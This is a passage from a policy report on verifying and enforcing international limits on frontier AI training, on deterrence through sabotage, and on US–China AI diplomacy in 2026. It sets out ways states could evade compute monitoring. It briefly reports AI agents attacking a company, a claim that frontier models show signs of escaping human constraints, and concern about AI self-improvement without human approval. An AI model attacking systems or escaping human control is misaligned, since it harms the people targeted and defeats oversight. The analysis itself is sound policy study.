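| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 | 2 | About 91,000 |

The first three rows are Parshall's, and the last applies his method to the limit in MIRI's treaty. He assumes that chips use less precise arithmetic that doubles their speed, and that inspectors always notice a hidden group when they visit. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. So random visits are a practical way to enforce a limit of 10^26, but enforcing a limit of 10^24 would take three times as many inspections as that agency carries out.

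Hurrying would not help a cheater much. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months instead of two years takes four times as many groups, so each visit is four times as likely to find one. With the same number of visits a year, inspectors would still have about a 95% chance of finding a group before the run ends. If the run takes two years, they would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one in the first six months.

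Electricity companies have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each used about as much power as a group of 16 chips. The utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into each area with the total on the customers' meters there, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

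But BC Hydro was looking for criminals on its own network. Parshall likewise assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data, which is reasonable when a government checks its own companies. If the government itself is cheating, it can falsify the records or power the site from a private plant, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters.

Insiders are the best hope of catching a government that cheats. A secret project needs technicians, electricians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Suppose 260 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 93%. If the government picks more loyal people and each person's chance falls to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 23%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accordingly rate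 whistleblower programmes as ready to use but uncertain in effect. Inspectors can also interview staff and compare their accounts. An authoritarian state can punish informants' families as well as the informants, so relying on insiders probably works better in the United States than in China.

### How much could a government hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They treat the million or so chips without a known owner as a rough upper bound.

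The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, considers what would happen if China began diverting chips a year before a deal. The project's researchers give an 80% chance that, if both governments are competent, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median estimate, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to *Additional research for Plan A*. The figure is so high because the scenario assumes the world will have far more chips by then.

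The same shares of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. If these were all as good as H100s, 20,000 could perform 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, 70 times the limit in MIRI's treaty, and 280,000 could complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. So a government could probably cheat on a low limit and might get away with repeating today's largest known training run. Keeping up with a frontier that was still growing would be much harder, but a treaty would have stopped that growth.

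A secret training run matters for longer when the rest of the field moves slowly. Parshall calculates that at today's rates of progress, better chips and methods overtake any run that lasts longer than about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed research and chipmaking, a run could last about two years before being overtaken. Such a treaty would therefore give inspectors more time to find a secret run, but also give the cheater more time to benefit from it.

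The required chance of discovery also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Parshall borrows a rule from research on inspections that a rational state cheats only if the probability of discovery is below gain/(gain + penalty). A 95% chance of discovery therefore deters a state unless it values success at more than 19 times the penalty. Those odds would deter almost anyone from cheating on a fishing quota, but they might not deter a government that thought superintelligence would make it permanently secure.

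### What could defeat the checks

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term threat to detection. MIRI's team assumes that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so a model that takes 145,000 chips today would take about 16,000 in two years and 600 in five. Satellites could still find a site with 16,000 chips, but probably not one with 600.

Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could use this method to train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware that no proposal would monitor. This method would cost more than ordinary training. Rahman thinks inspectors could close this gap in monitoring by combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections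 and ordinary intelligence work.

The growth of inference also makes training runs easier to hide. If a country uses 5 million H100-equivalents to serve customers, a training run the size of Grok 4 needs about 3% of them for 100 days, and one of 10^24 FLOP needs 0.006%. Detecting the smaller run would take about 50,000 random checks. Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes, and most of that work looks like inference.

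Some dangerous research needs few chips, so MIRI's treaty would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, considers how inspectors could check such restrictions. Counting chips reveals little about whether a small team has found a better algorithm. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, employment records and informants, which are the most intrusive methods and among the hardest to evaluate.

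### What is ready now, and what would take years

Researchers in this field are cautiously optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware. They expect verification to be much less successful for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments would resist detailed inspection.

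Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Any one of them could in principle be enough if fully developed, and together they would cover each other's failures. The last three rely on people and need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until much more research has been done. For example, the H100 chip already has a protected area for running programs that its owner can't read or alter, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this feature needs more development before a treaty could rely on it.

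In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect that fitting equipment to chips that inspectors were already tracking would take one to two years. Both forecasts assume strong political support, which has been missing. Two years after the first estimate, published tests with working hardware had covered only single chips or individual parts of the system.

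An inspectorate would also need staff who could keep up with advances in AI. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, proposes a new organization modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, which already loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. Inspection methods for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

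Until the technical methods are ready, governments can rely on more physical access instead. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This works with existing technology and reveals no secrets about the model. A complete shutdown of declared chips is therefore easier to verify today than a rule that lets companies keep serving customers but forbids them to train new models, although it would cost far more.

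## Could states stop a rival that refuses to agree?

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but other governments have to end it. They would also have to end such runs in a country that never signed the agreement. Their options range from withholding the agreement's benefits to bombing data centres.

| Measure | Who could use it | Where it works best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an agreement's benefits, such as trade in AI services | Members with a large joint market | Countries that depend on that market | A government may expect far more from ASI than from trade |
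| Financial and trade sanctions | The United States, the European Union and China | Small and middle-sized economies | Another large economy may keep trading |
| Cutting off chips, repairs and cloud services | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Nearly everywhere except China | Chips already in the country go on working for years |
| Cyber sabotage | States with skilled hackers, such as the United States, China, Russia and Israel | Sites that hackers or bribed staff can reach | The project may recover |
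| Strikes on data centres | States with long-range weapons, or neighbours with drones | Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector | War |

Economic pressure has a modest record. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged that sanctions were at least partly successful in about a third of 204 cases since 1914, and in about half of the cases with modest aims. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition of their work had counted as successes, and accepted only five. Getting a state to give up superintelligence would be an ambitious aim. The trade measures in the Montreal Protocol worked because no country expected CFCs to make it permanently secure.

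On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial site was hit in Bahrain, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack, not trying to stop an AI project. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest AI sites to become high-value targets in future wars. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for the American think tank CNAS (2026), raised the possibility of striking Chinese data centres before China develops AGI. The idea has been widely criticized as reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

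### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect other states to see an ASI project as a threat to their survival, whether or not its owner keeps control of the ASI. A government that foresees sabotage has less reason to start such a project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

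States would begin the sabotage covertly, for example by spoiling a training run. If the rival carried on, they would move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, states would say which projects alarmed them, build unfortified data centres far from cities, and develop inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. The clearest trigger for sabotage in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

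MAIM needs four conditions, and nuclear deterrence satisfies each of them better.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the threat | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch | Large data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are not |
| They recognize the danger point | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual |
| The response works | Enough missiles would survive to retaliate | Sabotage may only delay the project |
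| The threat does not itself cause a war | Nobody has to fire unless someone attacks | Carrying out the threat means attacking first |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the last difference fundamental, because the Cold War stayed cold only as neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that they never meant MAIM to work like Cold War deterrence. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need to be able to survive an attack and hit back. They add that the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. Anonymous sabotage can still damage a project, but the victim then can't tell whose demands it has to meet.

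### Would rivals recognize the danger in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that American intelligence could make two opposite mistakes. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was about to build superintelligence. Or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips, as it apparently failed to anticipate DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Even if a government has only a 1% chance each year of mistaking each of 20 foreign projects for an imminent threat, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 87%.

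The trigger is also hard to define. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and that developers can improve it considerably after training. A government could move towards a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic fits this description, since AI took on more of the research with no obvious day when the recursion began. MIRI's essay also argues that the plan is circular, because threats are supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs that access to know when to carry out a threat.

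Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to ASI at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But uncertainty about whether a rival has crossed the line is a bigger problem than vagueness about the response, because a recursion, unlike a power grid failure, might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

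### Would sabotage stop the project?

A developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from its last saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the simulation exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. If each successful attack delayed a developer by two weeks, its rival would need 13 attacks to delay it by six months.

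Physical attacks would do more damage, but Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that the industry is exposed today. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, the chip supply chain is fragile, and fortifying everything would take time and money away from research. They are probably right about the next few years, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better hardware and algorithms to make a deterrence regime temporary, because saboteurs will have less to attack.

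A delay might be enough if the attacker only wants to keep up with its rival, since the leading countries are months apart in AI development. A delay is much less useful for preventing loss of control over AI, unless someone uses the time to make AI safer.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique published by RAND, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, while a state that defies it loses, at worst, the same thing, so it has little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance has other disadvantages, because the state must spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions to everyone. They add that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push even a determined racer towards safer ones. This reply works best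 if the later steps on the ladder are credible, but those steps are the most likely to start a war.

### Would it start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the victim can deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

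A rough calculation shows when an attack would make sense. Suppose Chinese leaders consider American domination half as bad as nuclear war, and a missile strike has a 50% chance of stopping the American project and a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. The strike makes sense only if they are more than 40% sure that the project would otherwise lead to domination. If the chance of nuclear war is above 25%, it doesn't make sense even if they are certain. A cyberattack with a 25% chance of success and a 1% chance of nuclear war makes sense if they are more than 8% sure. Governments can therefore credibly threaten a cyberattack on slight evidence, although it is also the measure a large project is most likely to survive.

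Fear could still push them further, because each side has a reason to attack first if it expects an attack as soon as it gets close to ASI. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to ASI creates this danger, with or without their proposal, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find that both a race and deterrence raise the risk of escalation. The objection is therefore stronger against MAIM as a permanent arrangement than as an alternative to an uncontrolled race.

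Whether a state would attack to stop a rival depends heavily on what its leaders believe AI can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack. If he is right, losing the race is less dangerous than proponents of MAIM suppose, and states have less reason to sabotage a rival. But Karl Mueller of RAND adds in the same volume that a state may attack because it wrongly expects a rival to gain such power. Drawing on related RAND work, Clark (2025) concludes in *Import AI 430* that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Advocates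 of a treaty still have to teach them this, because a government that expects little from AI has no reason to restrain it.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds that China would make the United States back down if the United States led in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China expects an American monopoly on ASI to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how a series of likely steps can lead to an unlikely outcome. Even if each step had an 80% chance, the total would be only 51%. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because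 it can't compete in AI by other means.

### Protection instead of threats

The main alternatives to MAIM have come from its critics at RAND. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, stay near the frontier, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. They do not try to win the race or slow it.

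The RAND plans would disperse and harden data centres, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want them to remain vulnerable under MAIM. Dispersal makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make an agreed limit harder to enforce later. Leaving laboratories open to foreign spies is also risky, because criminals and terrorists could use some of the same weaknesses to steal a model. Someone who mainly fears a war between the United States and China should prefer protection, but it does little for someone who mainly fears losing control of ASI, because it lets both countries build it.

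### Threats work better with an agreement

An agreement would fix several of MAIM's weaknesses. It could replace a vague trigger for sabotage with a visible one, such as an undeclared cluster of chips or a refusal to admit inspectors. MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line at chip factories and concentrations of computing power, so that a saboteur can act before anyone has a dangerous model. An agreement would also show that the enforcer accepts the same limit. Delaney notes that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, because it would appear to be trying to win.

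The agreement also needs a threat behind it, because a critical report from inspectors won't deter a government that expects to become invulnerable. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gains. That could deter secret work only if others discovered the work before it succeeded.

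Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They describe deterrence as scaffolding for enforceable agreements and say its more stable forms include verification. On that reading, threats can get suspicious governments to negotiate and give them a reason to keep their word. But threats are a poor substitute for an agreement, because without one each government must guess what its rival is building, what its rival will tolerate, and when the next attack will come.

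### Two great powers against a third country

The United States and China can't safely force each other to stop, but together they could put great pressure on almost any other country. They have received more than four-fifths of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. If they agreed, a third country that lost access to American technology could no longer turn to China for chips, or for trade to soften the sanctions. Fearon thinks they might find a common interest in containing AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that AI would be harder to police, because the same scientific work has enormous peaceful benefits.

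The superpowers did sometimes work together in this way. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from both superpowers and several European governments made South Africa call off the test. But South Africa continued its programme in secret and went on to build six bombs.

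Cooperation can also lapse. China and Russia voted with the United States for increasingly severe UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. North Korea kept its weapons, partly because China, its main trading partner, did not want the regime to collapse. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions.

Force is possible against some countries. In June 2025 American bombers and cruise missiles badly damaged three Iranian nuclear sites. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Beijing's response was relatively muted despite its close ties with Iran, although Chinese state media worried that China's own underground sites were vulnerable. The attack delayed Iran's programme, but inspectors then lost their continuous view of it, which made it harder to know what Iran did next. International law would be another obstacle, since the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with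 the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could seek that approval together, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it.

Those three countries also have nuclear weapons, as do India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so bombing their data centres would risk the catastrophe that enforcement is supposed to prevent. The great powers would have to rely on chips, money and sabotage against them. These methods should keep any of them from matching today's largest training runs for some years. They would not reliably prevent a run just above the far lower limit in MIRI's treaty, and they would work less well as algorithms improved. Two cooperating great powers could therefore probably enforce a high limit on most of the world for a while, as long as neither came to see a third country's project as useful against the other.

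## Are the United States and China willing to agree?

Almost every plan for limiting AI depends on cooperation between the United States and China. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI's dangers and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what it builds. Even so, they had made more progress in seven months than in the previous three years, when most AI diplomacy took place at large summits.

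### The summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed, and none of the four placed a legal duty on any government.

| Meeting | United States | China | What came of it |
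|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | A shared warning and a regular scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | A plan to define severe risks, and voluntary promises by sixteen companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary aims, largely about access to AI and its benefits |

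As the summits grew, their agenda shifted away from catastrophic risks. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Broad summits can attract many signatories, but mostly to statements that require little of them. A 2024 Council of Europe treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights and democracy, exempts national security and does not include China.

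In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research but may not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The dialogue is a meeting where governments exchange views. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

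Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles of two years earlier. That is right about the United States, but both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration, so China's position changed much less.

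### From Beijing to Washington

Although Washington rejected global rules, it was willing to talk to China directly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Biden administration had held one such round in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second.

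The new talks began amid considerable hostility. Shortly before the visit, Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project saw only uncertain promise in the new channels, but a commentary from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

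In September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US government to help arrange one. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments both dismissed the idea on 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance.

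The following week, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI between the two governments. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public statements. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Within hours, Xi stood next to him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

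The Washington summit produced written commitments from both governments to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both commitments. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

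### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

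Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes as minimal. They also discussed superintelligence but did not define it. On the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

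The two statements could both be true, because a government can accept a few bilateral guardrails and still refuse worldwide rules. But Trump named no guardrail, so it is impossible to tell what he had accepted.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, where Xi says the two countries "should" coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The same account reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up a plan for strategic stability. The account therefore records a Chinese wish on AI, not a joint decision.

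On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

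The two governments' accounts of the year match on only a few points:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Written: the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Written: the "AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel | Written: for "SI incidents" | Written: for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Official texts still say "AI" |
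| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Not in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Guardrails | Trump, in remarks | Xi urges coordination on safety |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Not in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |

The two governments' different names for AI could cause trouble if negotiators later try to limit superintelligence in the strict sense, because they will need another word for it. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the White House text does not refer to ASI, which the proposed treaties would ban. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' September texts together, and they are nearly identical apart from the name. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*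 (2026).

Bessent's military understanding follows a better-documented one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that statement. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, but it rests on one official's recollection. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision but hardly controls it.

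### Why Washington holds back

American officials describe AI as a race with a single winner. Bessent said that if China won it, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a government that believes this will accept a great deal of danger before it pauses. But the belief also gives Americans a reason to want a deal. If losing would be unbearable for the United States, it presumably would be for China too, and Chinese leaders will not let the United States win unopposed.

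Many in Washington also doubt that China would keep its word, and the accusations of theft and mass distillation have strengthened those doubts. This distrust is a better reason to demand inspections than to refuse to negotiate. Neither government has publicly proposed inspections to the other. Former officials whom Chow quotes argue that talking serves American security whatever China intends, because it shows Washington how far Chinese AI has advanced and where it is vulnerable.

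AI companies disagree about whether to slow down. While Altman and Amodei were asking for a slowdown, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who happened to be on stage and put him on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience. Nvidia sells chips, so it would lose a lot of business if the largest training runs stopped. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not support the call for restraint either. A president who prefers to move fast can therefore find important companies that agree with him.

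The administration is, however, willing to control AI. It has used export law to shut down two Anthropic models and has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. But it rejects sharing that control with an international body, which makes a worldwide agency very unlikely while Trump is in office. A bilateral deal that his own officials would enforce is easier to imagine.

### Why Beijing holds back

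Chinese critics see the proposed slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" by a company whose advantage was shrinking. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said China doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down, and that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power.

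China's suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei wants the United States both to negotiate a speed limit with China and to keep refusing it advanced chips. To Beijing, this looks like a request that China stop while it is behind and stay there. The American reply is that selling China chips before they can be monitored would help it go faster. A deal could meet both concerns if China received chips only for declared data centres that inspectors can visit, but this would take more trust than either government has shown.

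Washington has tightened the controls while negotiating. Its rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Looser controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Even before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), the consensus among Chinese commentators was that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the race.

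China also gains influence from the open-weight models its companies give away. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

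At the same meeting, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave China's approach some unexpected support. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, its engineers first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they defended the company with an open Chinese model instead. His story is evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, though it does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. A treaty that restricted the release of weights would require Beijing to give up one of its most popular exports.

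Official concern in China is nevertheless growing. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Two months earlier, the foreign ministry had dismissed similar warnings from Americans as fear-mongering.

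These positions are compatible if Beijing accepts the danger but rejects an American-designed remedy that leaves the chip controls in place. But an essay in a party journal isn't policy, so a stronger sign would be a Chinese rule that limits training or automated AI research at home, or an offer to let foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre.

### How much public and expert support is there?

Outside the two governments, many people want tighter limits. More than 100,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. Because both Bannon and former Democratic officials signed, the statement is harder to dismiss as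 partisan.

Opinion polls in the United States also show support for limits on AI, but the answers depend on the question. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Gallup, which does not campaign on the issue, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. But 79% also thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

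Many Americans evidently want both safe AI and a lead over China. A slowdown by both countries could satisfy them, but one by the United States alone might not, and politicians can cite the polls in support of either goal. Comparable polls on a slowdown are scarce in China, where people trust AI far more than Americans do. Chinese leaders are therefore under little public pressure to slow down, though they are also freer than American leaders to do so without voters' approval.

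Experts from the two countries have gone further in unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019 and have published a joint glossary, which could reduce confusion over terms like "super intelligence". Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines for AI. One is that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

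That red line covers much of what proposals to ban recursive self-improvement would prohibit, so scientists from the two countries have already agreed on wording for it, but their governments have not adopted it. China Focus attributes this partly to a divide in Washington between the researchers who attend such dialogues and the security experts who advise Congress. The Chinese researchers are closer to the state, which gives them influence at home but makes Americans wonder whether they speak for themselves. The essay also doubted that any official framework for AI cooperation would emerge under Trump, but the September summit produced a thin one.

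The two governments have become more willing to cooperate, but the amount of cooperation needed has probably grown faster. AI development has sped up. METR published its finding of faster progress at Anthropic two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, and no laboratory in either country has slowed down because of anything the two governments agreed. Each summit produces one or two modest steps, while a frontier developer may release several generations of models in a year.

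### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

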